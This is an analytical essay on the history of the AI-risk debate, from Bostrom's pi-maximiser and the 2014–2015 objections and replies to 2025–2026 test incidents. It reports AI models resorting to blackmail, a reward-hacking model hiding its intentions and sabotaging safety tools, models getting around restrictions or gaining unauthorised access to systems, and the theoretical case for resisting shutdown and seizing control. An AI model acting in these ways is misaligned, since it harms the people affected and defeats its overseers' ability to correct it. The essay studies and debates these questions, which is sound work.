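One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. By the orthogonality thesis, such a machine could be superintelligent. Pi has infinitely many decimals, so the work never ends. More computers would produce more digits, which gives the machine a reason to acquire computers and the energy and materials to make them. It would produce fewer digits if people switched it off or changed its goal, so it also has a reason to prevent both. It could gain by destroying people, because they might interfere with the work and their bodies and cities contain useful matter. The engineers presumably wanted it to leave people alone, but they didn't include that in its goal. The machine cooperates with people while it depends on them, but Bostrom writes that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expects to produce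 more digits by destroying them.

A machine has much more reason to seize control if its goal has no upper limit. Suppose cooperating would yield one unit of digits, seizing control a thousand, and a failed attempt none. A machine that maximised the expected number of digits would try to seize control as soon as its chance of success passed one in a thousand, unless waiting would improve the odds. If the engineers had told it to compute a million digits and stop, seizing control would gain it almost nothing.

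Bostrom argues in a footnote that a machine told to make 32 paperclips could still use unlimited resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. But this follows only if the machine maximises its expected success and has no penalty for effort. A machine that needed only 99 per cent certainty, or lost points for every hour it ran, would stop checking. The argument is therefore strongest for maximisers with open-ended goals, and it is far from obvious that the AI systems people build are of that kind.

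### Five objections

Searle had been a critic of AI since 1980, when he published the Chinese Room argument. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to write sensible answers to questions in Chinese. He understands none of it, and Searle held that a computer running a program understands nothing either. His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in the 9 October 2014 issue of the New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes its central claim, that superintelligent computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle agreed that behaviour is enough if people only want a computer to fly planes or win at chess. But he argued that if people fear a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness.

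In a passage that appears in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle conceded that he could easily imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human they recognised. He ruled out only computers that set out to do so from their own desires.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Brooks, formerly of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was running Rethink Robotics when he wrote the essay that Robohub republished on 11 November as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He wrote that deep learning could teach a machine to pick out pictures of cats, but gave it no intent or overarching goals. The Roomba, which he thought was perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world, did not know that humans existed and treated a person in its path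 like any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would need an intent to do harm, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools better than theirs. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, but that a malevolent AI would probably take centuries.

The Roomba that Brooks offered as reassurance can't tell people from furniture, which is harmless mainly because the robot is small and slow. Bostrom's pi machine would also act without regard for people, but with far more power.

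On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited other thinkers to comment. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said the goal itself comes from somewhere else. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, so there is no reason to expect the same of every intelligent system. An editor later quoted this passage to introduce Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

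Kevin Kelly's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* treated the danger as an engineering problem. If people disliked an AI's decisions, they would change its algorithms, and as far as Kelly could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. The frightening case was an AI that reprogrammed itself so that nobody outside could alter it. Kelly considered this one possibility among many and found it "unclear how an unalterable program is an advantage to an AI". He thought an AI might just as well let anybody change it. In the same paragraph, however, he came close to conceding the point he was arguing against when he noted that evolution had made human minds hard for their owners to reprogram, and that AIs might need "the same self-protection".

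In December, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that the popular fear of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprints much of his essay. He wrote that a calculator does not start making its own calculations, that a computer virus is autonomous but not intelligent, and that Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* winner, had "zero autonomy". He also thought that full AI within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, a claim about timing rather than goals. According to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he warned that unjustified fears could lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that might save lives.

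| Critic | What the objection denies | What it implies about the pi machine |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A computer can have goals of its own | It has no wish to find digits, and only people can treat its output as digits |
| Brooks | Anyone can build such an agent soon | Nobody knows how to make a machine understand that people might switch it off |
| Pinker | Intelligence brings a desire for power | It would have no urge to dominate anybody |
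| Kelly | A machine gains by protecting its program | It has no clear reason to stop engineers from giving it another task |
| Etzioni | An intelligent program acts without being told to | It waits, like a calculator, for somebody to press a key |

None of the five argued that it is easy to say exactly what one wants from a machine. Kelly came closest, because he thought engineers would spot and correct mistakes, so nobody would need to get the goal right the first time. That November, the blog Utopia or Dystopia pointed out that the sceptics did not claim human-level AI was impossible in principle. Even Searle thought people might someday build a machine that duplicated the brain, including its consciousness.

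Each side explained the other's views by psychology. Brooks called worry about evil AI "pure fear mongering", and Etzioni traced it to a fear of becoming irrelevant. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where many of Bostrom's supporters wrote, said that Etzioni's view "must be motivated cognition". Both sides also had interests at stake. Brooks sold robots and Etzioni ran an AI laboratory, and a frightened public would have been bad for both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the reply, depended on donations from people who took the danger seriously.

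### The replies from Muehlhauser and Russell

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, answered the Edge contributors on 18 November in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He suggested that some of them probably had not had time to read Bostrom's book. He told Pinker that nobody at MIRI expected machines to be megalomaniacs. He argued that taking over the world would be useful for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have, and he used the pi machine to explain why.

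He answered Kelly with Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to guard its present goal because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. He allowed an exception for an agent that strongly trusted the people altering it to do the job better than it could, but he did not expect a superhuman AI to trust humans in that way. He also cited a case Kelly had missed, in which automated trading programs nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital before any human could react.

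The reply to Kelly is convincing for any machine with a fixed goal and a long time to pursue it. The reply to Pinker is less complete. It shows that control of the world would be useful to the pi machine, but people often do not try to get things that would be useful to them, because the attempt would be too difficult or risky or because they do not plan that far ahead. Muehlhauser also needed the premise that the machine would be powerful and single-minded enough for the attempt to be worthwhile.

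Stuart Russell's comment on Edge, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, arrived later than most. Its title refers to Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". Russell conceded that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, including those about machines that suddenly become conscious and evil, but complained that many contributors had answered those arguments and ignored Omohundro's and Bostrom's. He argued that to be dangerous, a machine only has to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that score well on whatever measure its designers give it, because that measure may not match what people value. He added that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and gain resources, because both help it with its task.

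Russell then gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often set the others to extreme values, because changing them may free up something that does affect the score. For example, if a program that runs a factory scores only output and cost, and each extra tonne of pollution saves a penny, it will let pollution rise as far as it can. If people care about a variable that the designers left out, the solution that scores best can be terrible for them. This problem is the best-supported part of the case for concern. It can arise without a machine resisting anybody, and people who write ordinary optimisation software already know about it.

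Russell was also more hopeful than Bostrom. In his answer to Edge's 2015 question, he proposed that machines learn what people value by watching them. A household robot could watch its owner in the mornings and learn that coffee is desirable, without coming to desire coffee itself. Machines could also learn from the enormous written record of what people do and how they feel about it. He admitted that this would be hard in practice, because humans are inconsistent and weak-willed. If his approach works, it undermines the claim that people cannot specify a safe goal, which the five critics had mostly left unchallenged.

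Less prominent writers answered Searle and Etzioni. Bill Hibbard thought Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A computer that drives a car can kill somebody whether or not it is conscious, and Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe. Etzioni's critics commented on a LessWrong post by SeekingEternity (2014). One argued that a "tool" which solves general problems becomes an agent once somebody puts it in a loop where it acts, looks at the result and acts again. He did not expect people ever to have intelligent tools for long without intelligent agents. Another commenter replied that this claim needed a much more rigorous argument, and that Etzioni was right not to equate tools with agents. Muehlhauser added that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994.

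### Where Pinker and Bostrom agree

Muehlhauser was glad that Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis. Pinker had written that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom could have summarized his own view the same way, but he saw it as a reason for alarm, whereas Pinker saw it as a reason for calm.

Pinker reasoned that if intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, somebody or something would have to add one, as natural selection did in humans. That is right, but intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, so somebody would have to add that too. Pinker and Bostrom disagree about the means to a goal. Pinker asked why a machine would want to depose its masters, as though it would have to want this for its own sake. Bostrom's pi machine would remove people without any such wish, for roughly the reason a builder removes trees from a site. To answer Bostrom, Pinker needed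 to argue that real machines would not reason this way, or would not be powerful enough for it to matter.

He later made an argument closer to the second of these. In 2022 he debated the future of large AI models with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found that one of their main disagreements was over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept. If it is not, nothing could have the overwhelming advantage that Bostrom's argument depends on. This is a better objection than the one about alpha males because it challenges a premise Bostrom needs.

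### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Neither side had a machine to test in 2014, but AI companies did a decade later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its 2026 follow-up covered cases where a model pursued its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker.

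Such tests are easy to overinterpret. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They thought researchers in both fields relied too heavily on anecdote and were too ready to see human traits in their subjects. A scenario in which blackmail is the obvious move can show that a model is capable of it, but gives little evidence of how often the model would do it in ordinary work.

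A language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so the blackmail may simply have been imitation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said that it had removed the behaviour from newer models. If that is correct, the blackmail is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, since a model trained on different stories might not have done it. Imitation may be easier to correct than a reasoned plan, but it does as much harm until it is corrected.

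A model can also pick up a goal in training that nobody intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. An experimental model, trained on real programming tasks, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Researchers had meant reward, the score a model earns in training, only as a sign of good work. The mismatch resembles the one in Bostrom's example of a sponsor who wanted to be happy and was given electrodes. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine's aims can come only from its users' directions.

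A model may also break a rule for instrumental reasons, because the rule gets in the way of its task, whatever that task is. In a 2026 assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. That July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. This second case is little evidence of the models' goals, because they were taking a test of hacking skill, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the test connected to the internet.

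Misaligned actions taken to complete a difficult task come closer to what Bostrom predicted. Suppose a restriction stands in the way of a model's ordinary task, and the model works around it instead of stopping. It could do this without having been told to value getting past restrictions, simply because it was trying to finish the task, as the pi machine tries to compute digits.

The model may have been reasoning instrumentally, but it may also have acquired a habit of persisting when blocked, because training rewards models for finishing tasks, or it may have been imitating a story. One way to distinguish these explanations is to change the situation so that getting past the restriction no longer helps with the task, though a single incident seldom allows that comparison. A model that was reasoning about means and ends should then leave the restriction alone, while one acting from habit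 or imitation would probably still try to get past it.

If Bostrom is right, a flaw of this kind would matter more in a more capable machine, because people would find it harder to correct. But none of these cases shows that a model has stable, long-term goals like the pi machine's, or that it seeks unlimited resources. Bostrom would reply that a machine with such goals might hide them. Anthropic did see rare cases of active obfuscation in earlier versions of Mythos Preview, but the company, which was judging its own product, did not think the model was good enough at deception to invalidate its evidence. Still, models have misbehaved in tests where people were looking for misbehavior, which is some evidence that they were not waiting to misbehave until they had an advantage.

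### Three claims, judged separately

The claim that machines want nothing is still disputed in Searle's sense, that a computer has no real desires. No test of behaviour could settle this, because Searle regarded behaviour as irrelevant. As a reason not to worry, however, the claim has been answered. A person playing chess against a computer will predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to protect its king, and Bostrom needs no stronger sense of "want" than this. Models that pursue unintended ends against their instructions have wants in this sense.

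Pinker's objection has also been answered as a reply to Bostrom, because Bostrom's argument did not rely on alpha-male psychology even in 2012. The objection was a fair comment on the films and some of the headlines. Kelly's claim that an AI has nothing to gain from an unalterable program fails for the reason Muehlhauser gave. Kelly's expectation that people would notice and correct bad behaviour has done better so far, as in the blackmail case, but it depends on people remaining able to correct it.

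The claim that AI will stay a tool has been answered, because companies deliberately made AI programs autonomous. Etzioni repeated his distinction between intelligence and autonomy in a later lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, where he described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a fancy calculator that was intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous. He was right about AlphaGo, and right that autonomy does not come automatically with intelligence. Companies added it because a program that can finish a job alone is worth more than one that waits for each instruction. Anthropic's staff now use models heavily as agents, mostly on work that people have set them. The LessWrong reader who expected tools and agents to arrive together was roughly right, but he had little evidence in 2014, when a sensible person looking at Watson would have sided with Etzioni.

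Brooks's version of the claim is harder to judge because his 30-year forecast runs until 2044 and there is no agreed way to measure a lizard's intentionality. He was right that physical skill would come slowly. In November 2026, Robohub covered an expert report that still listed robots with capable bodies among the grand challenges of AI. But he was wrong to assume that a machine would need dexterous hands before its goals could matter, because so much of the world's business now runs on software that other programs can access.

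The objection that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous has also been answered, without an experiment. In Searle's own example, robots that aren't conscious kill every human they recognise. He could have replied that a conscious programmer supplies the malice, but Bostrom was worried about engineers giving a machine a bad goal by mistake. Searle died in September 2025, and two months later Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) still used his Chinese Room argument to separate computation from human thought. That argument may be correct about minds, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine without a mind would be safe.

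## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and the claim that worry was premature

Someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about goals and still think it was much too early to worry. Andrew Ng of Baidu made the best-known version of this objection in a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and suffer terribly from pollution, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

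The reporter had asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years. Ng did not answer directly, but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", citing machine translation as evidence. Programs that translated English into Chinese had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way. He added that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that he didn't know.

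In this first version Ng was explaining his own choice of work, but in later versions he was commenting on other people's. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had no objection to committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to sit on one. He went further in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer he wrote on Quora while at Baidu. There he pointed out that nobody had landed on Mars yet, and complained that policymakers were starting to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

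Other heads of corporate AI research said similar things. Yann LeCun said in an early 2015 interview that some things were so far out that people could write science fiction about them but had no reason to worry yet. He also warned that the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth, so progress that seemed to be accelerating would very likely hit some limit. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who had helped Ng start the company's deep learning project, was the only one of the three to give a specific period. He said he was not worried for "the next, say, 40 years".

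The argument combines three claims: advanced AI is very far off, nobody knows how to build it, and effort spent on its dangers now is wasted. None of these claims follows from the others. Doctors may not know how to cure a disease and still find a cure next year. An event a century away may still require work now if that work takes long enough.

### What the comparison leaves out

The Mars comparison makes the third claim look obvious. Before Mars can be overcrowded, people have to land there, survive, build cities and raise many generations of children. Each step would be visible long before the next, so planners on Earth can safely wait. Ng's comparison is fair if AI also advances through visible stages with long gaps between them. But if Good's intelligence explosion is possible, the last stages could pass too quickly for anyone to respond.

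In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article, Russell objected to Ng's comparison because people were already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. By contrast, nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

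Russell's version favours his own side. Engineers planning a Mars mission would think about air very early, because the mission fails without it. If unsafe AI failed as plainly as a spaceship without air, companies would have to make AI safe before they could sell it. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, Russell made a similarly hopeful comparison with nuclear fusion, whose researchers treat containing the reaction as one of their field's main problems. He thought control would inevitably become just as central to AI.

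A fusion reactor that cannot contain its reaction produces no power, whereas insecure software often sells well. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who says security tends to lag behind capability because researchers take little interest in securing something until they know it can exist, and because security costs money without adding features. AI is software, and companies have already sold models with known faults, so Fisher's account probably fits AI better than the fusion comparison does. That weakens the case for waiting until the industry needs safety for its own purposes.

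Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, compared fearing runaway AI to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner. This was a harsher comparison than Ng's, because a Mars colony would need a great deal of engineering but a warp drive may be impossible. Brooks thought that when people saw a program do one thing well, they assumed it could do everything else that a person with that skill could do. A program in 2014 could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could not have told a robot where to hold the baby's bottle.

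This was a sound warning about the programs of the time. But Brooks also wrote that those programs labelled pictures much better than specialists would have predicted five years earlier. He recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning, had no future. Both facts are reasons to distrust confident forecasts, including his own forecast of centuries.

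### Rutherford, Szilard and heavier-than-air flight

Russell used a story from physics to answer the claim that there was no known path. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom set off the next. Russell concluded in a 2014 comment on Edge that an expert may call something impossible only hours before a discovery proves him wrong. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe retold the story in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, November 2016), adding that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

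The story is memorable because its outcome was so surprising, which makes it poor evidence of how often experts' dismissals are wrong. Estimating that would require collecting all their dismissals, including the many that proved correct. By contrast, physicists have hoped for fusion power stations since the 1950s and are still waiting.

The figure of one day also covers only the time it took to have the idea. Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and the following March Szilard showed that it gives off neutrons when it does. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, nearly twelve years after the "moonshine" remark. That is far less than a century, so the case refutes the inference from "nobody knows how" to "nobody will know for centuries", but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI was close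 in 2015.

Szilard's story is also relevant to whether early effort is wasted. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, years before anyone had produced a working reaction or knew which material to use.

MIRI made the point about ignorance in a more balanced way, using the example of the aeroplane. A well-informed person in 1850 knew of many failed attempts at flight and could reasonably doubt that anybody would succeed within 60 years, but had no grounds for confidence that success was centuries away. MIRI conceded that people thinking about AI might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

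Brooks had drawn the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty and told his readers to relax. He cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found that experts did no better than anyone else, and that people tended to predict a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that nobody knows when it will arrive. Sotala replied that if nobody knows, nobody should be very confident in either direction. He was right, and the same reply applies to Ng, who wrote on Quora that no researcher could predict when the next breakthrough would come. If so, nobody could know that it would take hundreds of years.

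### A twenty-year preparation

Many sceptics assumed that the people who were worried thought advanced AI was imminent. Searle's review of *Superintelligence* described an "impending apocalypse". But Luke Muehlhauser wrote in November 2014 that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the leading researchers did. MIRI quoted a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, in which the median dates for human-level AI were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance. Bostrom thought these dates were too early, and that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even 2100.

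Muehlhauser wanted the work to start anyway because he thought it would take "several decades of careful preparation". MIRI later argued that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if a safe version was 250 years away.

The risk of waiting depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose it takes 20 years. The survey's medians give a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Work begun in 2014 would be finished in 2034, and interpolating in a straight line gives a chance of about 25 per cent (10 + 40 × 10/26) that human-level AI arrives first. Work begun 16 years later, in 2030, would be finished in 2050, when the chance of being late is 50 per cent, about twice as high.

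Later dates reduce the risk, but waiting still increases it. If both dates are 20 years later, at 2044 and 2070, and the chance rises evenly from zero in 2014, starting in 2014 leaves about a 7 per cent chance of being late, compared with about 19 per cent for starting in 2030. Waiting adds no risk only for someone who sees no chance of human-level AI before 2050, which is roughly what Ng's "hundreds of years" implied.

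The example is crude because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast, and being late does not guarantee a disaster. It also assumes that work done in 2014 counts towards the 20 years. If nobody can do anything useful until the machines exist, starting early gains nothing.

Russell's own example was an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Unlike the asteroid's impact, human-level AI has no known date. Anyone who would rather wait therefore needs a warning sign that comes early enough to leave time to prepare.

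### AlphaGo and Etzioni's canaries

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had guessed in 2014 that a win over a top player might take ten years. The first game ended the night before Ng's talk in San Francisco, where he still repeated the Mars comparison.

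Success at one board game is weak evidence of general ability. But Go has fixed rules, and programmers had been measuring their progress at it for decades, so it should have been much easier to forecast than human-level AI. If specialists were wrong by eight years about Go, their estimates for human-level AI needed a wide margin of error in both directions.

Some researchers became more confident instead. That September a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found no argument or evidence in the report for this claim. He attributed it to tribalism, and compared it to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The comparison is fair, since superhuman AI had long been one of the field's goals. But Russell was using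 psychology to explain away his opponents' view, much as they had done to him.

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni made the question of timing more concrete by naming four "canaries", abilities whose appearance would be an early warning of human-level AI. He did not count success at games as a canary, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical reply on LessWrong, reprints his whole article.

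| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning problems | A machine that identifies, frames and shapes its own learning problems | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, including in unusual situations | Met in limited areas |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of cases | Partly met |
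| Limited Turing test | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's canaries, his proposed warning signs, to be triggered. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. One commenter on the LessWrong reply pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best machine score on puzzles of this type from 63 to 71 per cent, against about 92 per cent for people. GPT-3 came out a few months after Etzioni's article, and by October Stanford HAI had interviewed him for *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) about a better Turing test. ChatGPT could discuss most subjects at length when OpenAI released it in November 2022, less than three years after he proposed the canary.

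Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. But the taxis drive only in areas their operators have chosen, so their service doesn't show that they can drive wherever a person can. In medicine, Google researchers reported in 2025 that their system AMIE diagnosed more accurately than family doctors in typed conversations with actors playing patients. That covers the interviewing Etzioni asked for, but not the physical examinations or the years of looking after the same patient.

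The learning canary is the hardest to judge. Given a goal, an AI agent can now collect data, train another model and check the result, which is much of what Etzioni described. It is less clear that an agent can choose a problem worth working on. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor's team sees a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily verified results, such as writing programs that must pass a test, where AI has improved rapidly. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, and at the current pace of progress the result may not hold for long.

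Etzioni promised that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. The LessWrong reply objected that a canary either means human-level AI is close, in which case there may not be ample time, or is not much of a warning. Its author compared the plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has started. Etzioni could have answered that "close" still meant decades, but four years after ChatGPT, AI models still get around restrictions during their work, so the time since the first canary collapsed has not yet been enough to produce robust controls.

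He also compared preparing for improbable disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies belief in God. The reply was that people insure their houses against fire, which is less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. That is clearly right on the surveyed researchers' estimate of a 10 per cent chance, which is too high to count as tiny.

### Ng's objection after 2023

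When Hinton, Bengio and others signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, Ng answered in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*. "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction," he wrote, no longer saying that the danger was too distant. He listed bias, job losses and the concentration of power as real risks, and promised to talk to people who disagreed with him because he respected some of them.

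By October, Ng was accusing some large technology companies of spreading the fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In his December statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he called AI a general-purpose technology like electricity and wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Constantin (2026) recalls in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng had estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years at about one in 10 million.

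That number implies extraordinary confidence. If Ng gave superhuman AI only a one in ten chance of arriving within the century, the chance that it then killed everybody would have to be one in a million. An engineer might justify such odds for a well-understood machine with a long safety record, but "I don't understand how" does not justify them. Hinton's 10 per cent is not based on a calculation either, though it implies much less certainty.

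Ng had not softened his view by September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and again accused the industry of stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin's outlet, which had reported on the latest warnings, found that they had spread through imitation rather than coordination.

Ng's latest statement came in an *Economist* podcast on 13 October, which the Russian state broadcaster RT covered in *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026). He said he saw no significant existential risk from AI. Experimental OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Senate was investigating. Ng called the break-in an engineering problem to solve, and said that AI becomes safer with each problem people find, much as commercial aviation did.

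The aviation comparison is a much better argument than the one about Mars, because it describes how engineers make things safe. But it assumes that people notice and survive failures. After an air crash, engineers can still look for the cause and airlines can make changes, whereas Bostrom's argument is about a failure that nobody could correct. So far AI failures have been small and people have learned from them, as Ng would expect. He and Bostrom now differ mainly on whether that will continue with much more capable machines.

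### Fast progress and slow effects

Other sceptics no longer argue that advanced AI is far off, but they still don't share the alarm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

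One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Another is driverless cars, which people resist despite their safety record. On this view, a forecaster who looks only at how a model performs in tests will expect its effects far too early.

This is a serious argument against expecting overnight change, and a better one than Ng's because rapid progress does not refute it. But it is strongest where somebody has to agree before AI is used. A hospital can decline to employ an AI doctor, but Hugging Face did not get to choose whether agents broke in. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, and don't treat slow effects as a reason to put off preparing. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want to measure progress towards AI that improves itself so that people have early warning.

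### Distance, path and wasted effort

Nobody who accepts the evidence of the past ten years can be confident that advanced AI is centuries away, and Ng has argued on other grounds since 2023. The view was unusual even in 2015, when the most-cited researchers gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2070. The milder claim, that AI able to do most human work is still decades away, remains disputed. Dean's 40 years will not be up until the mid-2050s, and he was saying how long he would be free of worry, which is harder to check than a predicted date for the arrival of such AI.

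Ng was being honest in 2015 when he said he could see no path, since nobody could have described one then. As a forecast about ability, his statement has not held up, because today's models descend from the deep learning he was then working on. They did need new ideas, as he said they would. One was to train on enormous amounts of unlabelled text, and on Quora he had named learning from unlabelled data as a promising direction. He was probably also right that people learn differently from machines, since models are still trained on far more text than any person reads. But machines turned out to be able to translate well without learning as people do. His other claim, that there is no realistic path from AI to human extinction, is still disputed, and he is still part of that argument.

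Neither of these claims implies that effort in 2015 was wasted. Long preparation has to start early even if the danger is distant, as long as there is something useful to do. Ng told Fusion that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. That could have been a good reason to leave it alone even if human-level AI had been ten years away. The evidence on whether anyone else knew how is what the first safety researchers produced.

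## The Puerto Rico open letter and the search for research that could be done at once

In January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to look for productive ways to work on the dangers of AI, a month before Ng told Fusion that he did not know how to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a new group in the Boston area, had invited AI researchers, industry leaders and specialists in economics, law and ethics to its first conference. It kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. On 11 January it published an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

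### "Robust and beneficial"

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that people should study how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and summarized the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction", "existential risk" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The signatories made no commitments and did not ask anyone to slow down.

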